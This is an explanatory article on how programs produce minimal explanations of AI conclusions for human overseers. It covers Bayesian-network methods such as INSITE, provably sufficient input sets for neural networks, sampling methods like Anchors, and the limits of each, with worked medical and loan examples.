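# Minimal explanations of an AI model's conclusions for overseers with limited knowledge

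## What a minimal explanation is and why an overseer needs one

A minimal explanation of an AI system's conclusion consists of the few inputs, pieces of evidence or internal steps that account for the conclusion. It is meant for an overseer, a person who must judge whether to accept the conclusion but cannot redo the work behind it. Researchers have been writing programs that produce such explanations since at least 1992. The early programs explained medical advice systems that reason with explicit probabilities, and later methods explain neural networks and language models.

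An anaesthetist in an operating theatre is an overseer of this kind. Suppose the patient's heart rate climbs and the anaesthetist suspects that the anaesthetic is too light. A monitoring program uses the same readings but gives the highest probability to a kink in the breathing tube. The two diagnoses call for different actions, and nobody in the room has time to check the program's arithmetic. ALARM, a research prototype from 1989, was such a program. It linked 37 variables of heart and lung physiology and turned routine monitor readings into probabilities for several emergencies.

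A program called INSITE, from 1992, explained the output of systems like ALARM. Its makers began with the user's surprise, and Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, list four possible causes of it:

- There are so many findings that the user cannot tell which of them matter most.
- The findings conflict, so their combined effect differs from what the user expected.
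- The user does not know the chains of reasoning, the paths through intermediate variables by which a finding bears on the conclusion.
- The user disagrees with the system's builders about what follows from the findings.

These call for different explanations. An anaesthetist who has too many readings to weigh needs only a shortlist. If the readings conflict, the explanation also has to include something that counts against the conclusion. If the anaesthetist doesn't know how a cause leads to a reading, the explanation has to include the steps in between. For example, a kinked tube keeps carbon dioxide in the blood, the carbon dioxide triggers stress hormones, and the hormones speed up the heart, so a fast heart is also some evidence for a kink. If the anaesthetist disagrees with the builders, no selection of facts will remove the disagreement, and the anaesthetist may be right. An explanation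 can then at most show where they disagree.

Surprise matters because catching errors is a large part of an overseer's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. To intervene, they argue, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. An overseer who has the responsibility but lacks that power provides only an illusion of control. Explanations help overseers recognize problems but don't give them the power to intervene.

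*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively for as long as the systems are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set their start at 2 December 2027 for systems under the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

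### What the explanation is about

The target is the output or unknown variable whose value or probability needs explaining, here whether the tube has a kink. The evidence is the set of observed facts the system used to reach its conclusion, and each fact is a finding. The belief change is the change in the probability the system gives the target from before it has the evidence to after.

"Explanation" has a second meaning in this field, and it is easy to slip from one to the other. A doctor who says that a kinked tube explains the fast heart is explaining the patient. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), call this the explanation of evidence, or abduction: the search for the values of the unobserved variables that best account for what people have observed. They distinguish it from the explanation of reasoning, which shows how the system got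 from the findings to its result. The anaesthetist already has the abductive answer, since "a kink" is exactly what came up on the screen, and wants to know why the program favours it. Minimal explanations in the sense used here are explanations of reasoning. (Lacave and Díez also describe explanation of the model, which displays the system's stored knowledge without reference to any particular case.)

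Explaining the reasoning matters even when the answer is correct. As Lacave and Díez point out, a faulty argument can reach a correct solution by accident, and a builder who checks only the solutions will miss the fault. An explanation should therefore be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output and not only what sounds plausible. For example, if a program reported a possible kink based on carbon dioxide alone, the explanation "The airway pressure is high" would be unfaithful, even though high pressure is a good medical reason to suspect a kink.

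How a reader understands an explanation depends on their mental model, which is what they believe about the subject and about how the system works. A reader may have either kind of knowledge without the other. An anaesthetist, for example, may know the physiology thoroughly but have no idea how a program combines probabilities. Lacave and Díez therefore treat the two kinds of knowledge separately.

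### Prior, posterior and log-odds

The probability of the target before the evidence is its prior, and the probability after is its posterior. The smallest useful case has two variables and one arrow, which runs from a kinked tube to the high airway pressure it makes more likely. The numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 operations, 20 involve a kink, so the prior is 2 per cent. The pressure reads high in 90 per cent of the operations with a kink, which is 18 operations, and in 5 per cent of the 980 without one, which is 49. A high reading therefore occurs in 67 operations, 18 of which have a kink, so the posterior is 18/67, or about 27 per cent.

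So a fairly reliable sign has raised the probability of a kink from 2 to 27 per cent, which is still less likely than not. People who look only at the 90 per cent tend to expect a much higher probability.

The same update is simpler in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem then becomes a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding if true) / P(finding if false)

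The prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The posterior odds are therefore 18 to 49, a probability of 27 per cent, as before. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 10, the prior log-odds are −1.69, the finding adds 1.26, and the posterior log-odds are −0.43. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here 1.26, is the finding's weight of evidence.

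Which finding looks most important depends on the scale used. Suppose an abnormal carbon dioxide reading is ten times as likely with a kink as without one, and that the carbon dioxide and pressure readings are independent once it is known whether there is a kink. The carbon dioxide reading adds 1.00 to the log-odds, less than the 1.26 from pressure, and raises the probability from 27 to 79 per cent. Pressure is therefore the stronger finding by weight of evidence, but carbon dioxide raises the probability more, by 52 percentage points compared with 25. If the readings arrive in the reverse order, carbon dioxide raises the probability by 15 points and pressure by 62, while the weights stay the same. A program that can name only one finding has to use some measure of importance, and the overseer will seldom know which.

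### Bayesian networks and the ASIA example

A Bayesian network extends this arithmetic to many variables. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable and arrows join variables that depend directly on one another, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its start. Each node carries a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

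P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The program can use this to compute the posterior probability of any variable given any findings. Builders often draw the arrows from cause to effect because, as Lacave and Díez observe, people find causal models easier to construct and understand, but the arrows don't have to be causal.

Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease, in 1988. It has eight yes-or-no variables and eight arrows.

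| Variable | Arrows come from |
|---|---|
| Recent visit to Asia | none |
| Smoking | none |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia |
| Lung cancer | smoking |
| Bronchitis | smoking |
| Tuberculosis or lung cancer | tuberculosis; lung cancer |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | tuberculosis or lung cancer |
| Breathlessness | tuberculosis or lung cancer; bronchitis |

The sixth variable is true whenever the patient has at least one of the two diseases. It is included because an X-ray in this model can show that something is wrong with the lungs but not which disease it is. Evidence can also change probabilities against the direction of the arrows. An abnormal X-ray makes lung cancer more probable, which makes it more probable that the patient smokes, which in turn makes bronchitis more probable. Smoking also affects breathlessness separately through lung cancer and through bronchitis. So even with only eight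 variables, "the patient smokes" does not fully explain why the network predicts breathlessness.

### Why neural networks are harder

The people who built ASIA named each of its nodes, but the parts of a neural network have no such labels. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a scan. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the final layer's numbers are the answer. A language model first converts pieces of text to numbers, and its final layer gives a probability for each possible next piece. Training adjusts the weights, often many billions of them, a little at a time to improve the answers. Nobody decides what any unit in the middle should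 stand for. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single idea may be spread over many units.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score, and a radiologist reviews both. The highlighted region shows the radiologist where to look, but the tool detected a pattern of numbers there that no medical textbook describes. Some methods explain such a system in terms of its inputs, which people can recognise, while others first work out what its internal parts do.

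### Short, faithful and understandable

An overseer needs an explanation that is short, faithful, and understandable to that particular person. It is hard to have all three. In a case with nine monitor readings, all nine may have moved the probability, some up and some down, so even a faithful account of two of them leaves out real influences. Making an explanation understandable can also make it longer. An anaesthetist who does not see why a fast heart rate points to a kink needs the links about carbon dioxide and stress hormones, which turn one line into three. The description that best fits a neural network's computation may use quantities the overseer has no words for, and translating it into familiar terms changes its meaning.

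In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people explain things to each other, and drew four conclusions. First, explanations are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. Second, explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened instead of some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. Third, explanations are social, because explainers fit them to what they think the listener believes. Fourth, causes matter more than probabilities in explanations, and a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a causal account comes with it.

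The finding about selection gives minimal explanations some support, since people are used to hearing a short list of causes. This support is weaker than it may look, because Miller is writing about everyday explanation and says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. A selection of causes can seem natural to people without being faithful or useful for catching a machine's mistakes.

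Contrast also shortens the answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, since only the difference between the two cases matters. The anaesthetist's real question is "why a kink rather than a light anaesthetic?" To answer it, we divide by the probability of the finding under a light anaesthetic instead of its probability under "no kink", which we used above. If a fast heart is about as likely with either, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the explanation can leave out the heart rate. High airway pressure is much more likely with a kink, so the explanation keeps it.

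Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the doubts of the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks that older theories of explanation could handle contrast even if it were universal. Whichever side is right, contrast shortens an explanation, but only if the system knows the foil, and overseers often do not state one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which deals with explaining robots' plans, treats any plan the person might have expected as the implicit foil, so the system needs some picture of the person's mental model before it can decide what to leave out.

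An overseer can also choose the wrong foil. High airway pressure distinguishes a kink from a light anaesthetic, but a breathing tube pushed too far down, into one lung, raises the pressure too. An anaesthetist who asked only why the model suspected a kink rather than a light anaesthetic would get a short, faithful and clear answer that left out this third possibility.

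## Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes an output

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has both a high income and no debt, or has a guarantor who will repay the loan if the applicant can't. One applicant meets all three conditions, and the program approves the loan. The loan officer who must sign the approval wants to know what the decision was based on. "There is a guarantor" is a complete answer, because the program approves any applicant who has a guarantor, regardless of income or debt.

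A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them keeps the output the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range. The guarantor alone is a sufficient set, and the range here is as wide as possible because each of the other inputs may be true or false. A claim of sufficiency is precise enough for a computer to prove or refute, which is rare among explanations.

### Sufficient, subset-minimal and smallest sets

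Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define sufficiency for a neural network that sorts its inputs into classes. Let f be the network, x the case to explain, and S some of its inputs. Write (x_S; z) for a mixed case that takes the inputs in S from x and all the others from another case z. Then S is sufficient if

class of f(x_S; z) = class of f(x), for every z within distance ε of x

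Distance usually means the largest change in any one input. With ε = 0.01, all the inputs outside S may change at once, each by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the output is a number, such as a probability, it must stay within a chosen tolerance of its original value.

The full set of inputs is always sufficient because it leaves nothing to vary, so the goal is to find a smaller one. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer members. In the loan example, {guarantor, income} is sufficient but not subset-minimal, because income can be removed. {Income, no debt} is subset-minimal because neither fact is sufficient alone. {Guarantor} is both subset-minimal and smallest.

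### The deletion algorithm

Most programs that look for provably sufficient sets in neural networks settle for a subset-minimal one. The standard method works by deletion:

1. Start with every input fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one input, so that it may vary over the range together with any inputs already free.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about every case in the range, whether the output can change.
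4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the input free. Otherwise fix it again.
5. Go on to the next input, until each has had one turn.

One pass over the inputs is enough, because an input that has to stay fixed early in the pass still has to stay fixed later, when more of the other inputs can vary.

If we try freeing the loan inputs in the order income, debt, guarantor, the income and then the debt can stay free because the guarantor still secures approval. The guarantor must stay fixed, because freeing it too would leave nothing fixed, and the program refuses an applicant who has none of the three. The result is {guarantor}. If we start with the guarantor instead, it can stay free because income and no debt together still secure approval. Neither the income nor the debt can then vary without risking a refusal, so the result is {income, no debt}.

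Both results are correct, and which one the officer reads depends only on the order. An officer who reads {guarantor} phones the guarantor, while one who reads {income, no debt} checks payslips and credit records and may never learn that a guarantor exists. If the payslips turn out to be forged, the second officer might refuse a loan that the guarantor would still cover.

The mistake comes from reading "enough" as "necessary". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the complementary idea of a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of inputs that can flip the output if they change. The loan has two of these, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. Either one would show the officer that no single piece of bad news can get the application rejected. Changing a group of inputs can flip the output if, and only if, the remaining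 inputs are not sufficient.

The order in which inputs are tried also affects the size of the set. A common rule is to start with the inputs to which the output is least sensitive. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 153 pixels with this rule and 231 when they went through the pixels in sequence. Whoever sets the order has some control over what the overseer sees, which matters if that party may want to mislead. Searches for circuits inside a network also lack a unique answer.

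### How a verifier proves sufficiency

A verifier can't try every value of a freed pixel, because there are infinitely many. It can work with intervals instead. Bassan and colleagues show this on a toy network with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1, which scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. Fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One unit in the middle of the network adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals through to the end gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 wins in every case, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient. (They are not subset-minimal, since the third input is sufficient alone.)

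Intervals can be too wide, so the verifier can fail to prove something true. For example, class 2 might still have won every time even if the two final ranges had overlapped. The verifier never certifies an insufficient set, but it may leave unnecessary inputs in the explanation. Exact verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In many networks each unit either passes on its total or outputs zero, so an exact verifier may have to check both possibilities for every unit, which makes about a million combinations for twenty units.

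### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, as with a sudoku. Showing that a set of inputs is *not* sufficient is one of these problems. Finding a case that changes the output may take a long time, but anyone can check that case by running the network on it. Showing that a set *is* sufficient means ruling out every such case, and nobody knows a quick way to check that in general.

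Finding a smallest set involves answering questions such as "Is there a set of at most five inputs such that, for every setting of the others, the output stays the same?" Even if someone guesses the right five inputs, checking the guess is itself a hard problem. The question belongs to Σ₂ᴾ (read "sigma-two-P"), the class of questions of the form "Is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds?" A problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Refaeli and colleagues credit Barceló and colleagues with proving in 2020 that finding a smallest sufficient set for a general neural network is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

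This means that, under standard assumptions, the number of verifier calls can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. An image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible sets of pixels. The deletion algorithm needs only 784 calls because it never reconsiders a choice, but for the same reason it doesn't show how much smaller the smallest set might be. Exponential growth is the worst case, so particular networks can be easier, and much of the recent progress comes from choosing easier networks.

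### Faster searches

To save time, Bassan and colleagues run the verifier on a smaller network, which they make by merging units that behave alike and widening the intervals to cover the resulting error. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the merged network is provably sufficient for the original. If the verifier can't free an input on the merged network, it produces a case that seems to change the output, and the program runs that case through the original network. If the output really changes, the input stays fixed; otherwise, the program splits some merged units apart and tries again. The search starts with 10 per cent of the units and adds 10 percentage points at each step. On traffic signs, the average time per image fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8. The largest of their three main networks, a classifier of small photographs, has about 4.2 million weights.

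Freeing many inputs at once would save more time, but testing them one by one does not show which can be freed together. In the loan example, the income or the guarantor can vary alone, but if both vary, the program may refuse the loan. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a budget. Suppose the bank's program applies the same rule as before by giving 1 point for a high income, 1 for no debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approving at 2 or more. The applicant has 4 points, so the budget is 2. Freeing the income could remove 1 point and freeing the guarantor could remove 2, so either can be freed alone, but freeing both could remove 3 and exceed the budget.

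For every input of a neural network, FAME computes an upper bound on how much changing that input could reduce the predicted class's lead over a rival class. It then frees the inputs with the smallest bounds, letting them all vary at once, as long as those bounds add up to less than the lead. The bounds are loose if every input may vary, so FAME first assumes that only a limited number do, frees at most that many, and recomputes the bounds.

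Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers built for small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image, although they report an average of only 241 for the full procedure. The explanation therefore still contained more than half of the image, and a tighter verifier might have freed many of the remaining pixels.

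A neural additive model avoids most of the difficulty by design. It has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Freeing an input can then lower the model's score by at most the amount its own small network's output can fall, whatever the other inputs do. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, sort the inputs by this maximum drop and free those with the smallest drops first. The inputs left fixed are provably a smallest sufficient set, because replacing a fixed input with a free one that has a larger drop never breaks sufficiency. On the loan's points system, the method frees income and debt, which can each lower the score by 1, and always returns {guarantor}. Once the inputs are sorted, the program can find the cut-off by repeated halving, so the number of calls on the whole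 model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

A purely additive model, however, can't represent inputs that matter only in combination. On a housing dataset, Refaeli and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.2 per cent for an additive model and 88.9 per cent for one that also had a term for each pair of inputs. But they proved that allowing interactions, even among a small fixed number of inputs at a time, makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-hard again. It becomes manageable if the interacting inputs fall into small separate groups. Even then, when they let up to four inputs interact on a bicycle-hire dataset, the search produced a usable answer within an hour for only 32 per cent of cases. They suggest fitting such a model to the interactions found in an ordinary network, but the proof then holds only for the fitted model, and an overseer of the original network would have to trust that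 the two match.

The search can also reuse work between verifier calls. An exact verifier finds combinations of active and inactive units that can't lead to a changed output. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores these combinations, called conflicts, and applies them to later calls that allow less variation. This made other verification tasks up to 1.9 times faster but helped little in finding the smallest set of inputs. When the verifier succeeds in freeing some inputs, the next call frees different ones, so the old conflicts may no longer hold. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the search could reuse.

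The table gives averages, with the results of an ordinary deletion search in brackets. Hardware and ranges differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are very informative.

| Source and method | Model | Inputs in the set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, merged units | digits, 7 hidden layers of 200 units | 204 (409) of 784 after 100 seconds | 122 (208) to finish |
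| Boumazouza and colleagues, FAME | digits, 2 hidden layers of 10 units | 225 (280) of 784 | 8.8 (13.9) |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, FAME | traffic signs, small convolutional network | 322 (338) | 7.4 (185) |
| Bassan and colleagues, additive model | breast cancer, one small network per input | 4.0 (16.6) | 36 (635) |
| Refaeli and colleagues, small groups | German credit applicants, additive model with pairs | 6.3 (13.3) of 20 | 216 (3,064) |
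| Elsaleh and colleagues, stored conflicts | traffic signs, convolutional network | 844 (849) | equal time limit |

A loan officer can read a list of four or six facts, but two hundred pixels are an explanation only if they form a shape that someone can recognise. All of these networks are also tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights, and Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

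### Sets that are sufficient most of the time

A cheaper option is to give up certainty. Instead of requiring the same output for every setting of the free inputs, we can require it with high probability:

P( class of f(x_S; Z) = class of f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here Z is a case drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and δ is the tolerated failure rate. A program can estimate this probability by sampling many cases. Anchors, a widely used method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, uses this kind of sampling and needs no access to the network's internals.

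Whether a set of inputs counts as sufficient depends heavily on the distribution. Suppose 90 per cent of the bank's applicants have no debt and 5 per cent have a guarantor, independently of each other. An applicant with a high income then fails only if they have debt and no guarantor, which happens in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of cases. This is below δ = 10 per cent, so {income} counts as sufficient. But an officer would want the explanation to mention the high earners who fail.

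Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to show that the sets from Anchors were strictly sufficient for 25 per cent of digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of small photographs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while their own method took between two minutes and almost three hours. The comparison is a little unfair because Anchors doesn't promise strict sufficiency, but an overseer who reads "these inputs settle the matter" will probably take it strictly.

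Sampling can also make explanations look better than they are. In their work on additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The sets shrank from 3.8 inputs to 2.7 on credit data, and from 5.6 to 3.0 on home-equity loan applications. But only 31 and 25 per cent of the shorter sets, respectively, were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the model's output.

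### What range the free inputs may cover

Even a strict proof covers only the stated range. In the digit experiments, ε was 0.01. With brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a free pixel could change by less than 3 of the 255 steps in a standard image file, which nobody would notice. The size of the explanation also depends on ε. When Bassan and colleagues raised ε from 0.007 to 0.012, the average set grew from 59 pixels to 219.

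Refaeli and colleagues made a larger change to the allowed range, using a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs per patient. They first let each measurement outside the set move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If blood pressure had a standard deviation of 20, for example, it could rise or fall by 2. The sets contained 29 per cent of the inputs on average, or about four. When the measurements could take any value seen in the training data, the average rose to 61 per cent, or about eight. A doctor who reads that four facts settle a diagnosis is unlikely to realise that this holds only if the patient's blood pressure stays within 2 points of its present value.

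If the inputs can vary only within a small enough range, the empty set can be sufficient. No slight disturbance then changes the output, but this doesn't show that the output is independent of the inputs. A very wide range includes combinations that never occur, such as a road sign surrounded by random coloured dots. The set then gets longer because it must fix the output even in cases the overseer will never meet. So an explanation of this kind is incomplete without its range, stated in units the overseer knows.

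### Sufficient for the model but useless to a person

A set of inputs can be sufficient for a model to reach its answer and still mean nothing to a person. The best-known evidence is a study of image classifiers, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The study looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold when every other pixel is masked with an average value. To find them, the program repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least. This method tests only one replacement for the missing pixels, whereas a verifier covers a whole range.

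On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks stayed 99 per cent confident when given, on average, less than 5 per cent of an image's pixels, or about 50 of 1,024. Carter and colleagues also reduced every test image to its best 5 per cent of pixels. Three networks trained on whole images scored 92.5, 94.8 and 93.3 per cent on these pixels, within half a percentage point of their scores on the full images. On a random 5 per cent of pixels, they did no better than guessing.

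People could rarely identify images from the same dots. Four participants classified 100 images with 5, 30 and 50 per cent of the pixels showing. At 5 per cent, they were right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the fraction of pixels shown (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between 19 per cent and more than 92 per cent is too large to be explained by who took part.

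Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: the network assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that have no recognisable content. They argue that the patterns are real regularities of the dataset, since new networks trained only on the reduced images did almost as well as networks trained on whole ones. This is not quite conclusive, because the first network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their positions alone may have partly revealed that prediction. The subsets were also specific to one network, which scored 94.8 per cent on them, while three others scored between 26 and 29 per cent. One of those three had the same design and differed only in its random starting weights.

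In larger photographs some of the surviving pixels are easier to interpret, but their locations are not reassuring. For a picture of a pizza they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. In the traffic-sign experiments of Bassan and colleagues, by contrast, 93 per cent of the pixels in the proven sets lay on the sign itself, compared with 60 per cent for Anchors. But the free pixels in those experiments could change only slightly, so the network still received nearly the whole picture.

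In the 2020 study, the subsets were also consistently smaller for wrongly classified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the wrong ones. An overseer who took a short explanation as a sign of a clear case would have had it backwards. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger and the answers more accurate, probably because the combined network needs several independent patterns to agree.

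Favouring pixels that people find sensible would easily make such explanations look better, but Carter and colleagues warn that this could lead users to think a model works as intended when it doesn't. A few dots of sky give an overseer good reason to distrust the network that relied on them, even though they can't help the overseer confirm that a photograph shows a traffic light.

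## Finding the evidence that changed a probability

A loan decision either stays the same or flips, so a program can test whether a set of inputs is enough to determine it. A probability is harder to explain because almost every finding changes it at least slightly. If a monitoring program puts the chance of a kinked tube at 79 per cent, removing one finding might change that to 78, a second to 60 and a third to 85. To explain the 79 per cent, the program has to measure how much each finding changed it and decide which changes are too small to mention.

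### Removing one finding at a time

INSITE, the program that explained ALARM's output, measured a finding's impact by computing the target's probability twice, once with all the evidence and once as if nobody had observed that finding. The impact is the distance between the two results.

INSITE used a distance called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible value of the target, let p be its probability given all the evidence and q its probability without the finding:

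KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

This formula can break down when a denominator is zero. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, replace it with the Hellinger distance, which always lies between 0 and 1:

Hellinger = √( ½ × Σ (√p − √q)² )

It also works for continuous targets. It weights a move from 0.90 to 0.91 more heavily than one from 0.50 to 0.51, because probabilities near 0 or 1 represent near certainty.

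Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate the method with six findings that together raise a target's probability from 0.097 to 0.20. Removing finding 4 lowers the probability to 0.11. The square roots of 0.20 and 0.11 differ by 0.116, and those of their complements, 0.80 and 0.89, differ by 0.049. Half the sum of the squared differences is 0.0079, and the square root of that, 0.089, is the impact of finding 4. The same calculation gives the impacts of the other findings.

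| Finding removed | Probability without it | Impact | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.009 | raises the probability |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.047 | raises it |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.058 | lowers it |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.089 | raises it |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.009 | lowers it |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.050 | lowers it |

Removing all six findings at once has an impact of 0.104.

### Choosing a threshold

Few people could say whether an impact of 0.05 is large. INSITE therefore let the user set the threshold indirectly, as a share α of the whole belief change. In the example the belief change is 0.103. With α = 0.5, the program goes halfway back from the posterior towards the prior, to 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.103 = 0.1485. The Hellinger distance between 0.20 and 0.1485 is 0.048, and this becomes the threshold. (The manuscript by Kyrimi and colleagues prints 0.48, which none of the findings would reach.)

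A doctor in an emergency department has no time to choose α, so Kyrimi and colleagues automate the choice. Their program starts at α = 0.5 and works down a fixed list of smaller values until at least half of the findings pass. Here findings 3, 4 and 6 pass at α = 0.5, so the program stops there.

The overseer then reads that one finding supports the conclusion and two count against it, even though the probability has doubled. Finding 4 appears to be the only support because finding 2, the second strongest, missed the threshold by about 0.001. Removing finding 2 would lower the probability to 0.15, undoing almost half of the rise. If finding 2 came from a faulty sensor, the explanation would give the overseer no reason to check that sensor. At the next value on the list, α = 0.45, the threshold would have been 0.043 and finding 2 would have passed.

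The stopping rule also makes the explanation longer as the evidence grows. With thirty readings, the program keeps lowering α until it can include fifteen of them or reaches the end of its list. Fifteen readings is hardly a minimal explanation, and overseers most need a short one when there are many readings.

### Supporting and conflicting findings

The program sorts the findings by comparing the direction of each one's effect with the direction of the overall change. The six findings together raised the probability. Removing finding 4 lowers it, so finding 4 supports the overall change. Removing finding 3 or finding 6 raises it, so these two conflict with the change.

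A target with more than two values needs more categories. Suppose an injury can be mild, moderate or severe, and the evidence as a whole makes "severe" more likely and the other two less likely. One finding may make both "severe" and "moderate" more likely. Kyrimi and colleagues call this effect mixed, and describe the finding as partly supporting or partly conflicting, depending on which part of the effect is larger.

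They also single out dominant findings. A finding is dominant if it points the same way as the evidence as a whole and removing it changes the probability more than removing all the evidence would. This can happen when other findings point the other way. Their program labels dominant findings "very important", which can mislead. In one of their cases, a network estimates the risk that an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. The risk is 11 per cent, which is 14 per cent higher than the average patient's (about 9.6 per cent). The explanation lists seven findings, four for the increase and three against, and marks three of the four as very important. All the evidence together raises the risk by only about 1.4 percentage points, so a finding can be labelled "very important" for changing the risk by little more than that.

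An overseer who saw only "11 per cent, slightly above average" might think the patient was unremarkable. The list shows a deeply unconscious patient with blood in the chest, whose good blood pressure and low lactate offset most of the extra risk. That is a good reason to include conflicting findings even in a short explanation, since the risk may be much higher if one of the reassuring readings is wrong.

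### Findings that hide one another

Leaving out one finding at a time fails when findings can substitute for one another. The ASIA network has a variable that is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Suppose tuberculosis has a probability of 1 per cent and lung cancer 5 per cent, independently, so the variable has a probability of about 6 per cent. If tests then show that the patient has both diseases, the probability rises to 100 per cent. Removing either result leaves it at 100 per cent because the other result is enough. Both findings therefore have an impact of zero, and the explanation for the rise includes neither.

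The same thing happens with AND. If a conclusion requires two conditions and both are false, either one is enough to rule it out, so removing the other changes nothing. Kyrimi and colleagues also count it as a failure when only one condition is false and the true one gets an impact of zero. This is less clearly a failure, because the false condition rules out the conclusion whether or not the other is true, so an overseer loses little by not hearing about the true one.

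The obvious alternative is to start from the prior and add each finding alone, as BANTER, a program for teaching medical students, did. This works well in the example of the two diseases, since either test result alone raises the probability to 100 per cent. But it ignores everything else known about the case. For instance, breathlessness is much weaker evidence for lung cancer if the doctor already knows that the patient has bronchitis, which would explain it. Adding breathlessness alone gives it the same impact whether or not the doctor knows about the bronchitis. Kyrimi and colleagues show this with two findings, A and B. Adding B alone has an impact of 0.14 whether A is true or false, but removing B from the full evidence has an impact of 0.11 if A is true and 0.23 if A is false.

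Testing every combination of findings would catch these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra finding, and the program has to recompute the target's probability for each combination. Six findings have 63 non-empty combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes how INSITE dealt with this. INSITE first estimated how long a full search would take. If that was too long, it removed findings one at a time, then checked its selection by removing all the unselected findings together. If the probability moved by more than the threshold, the selection was unreliable.

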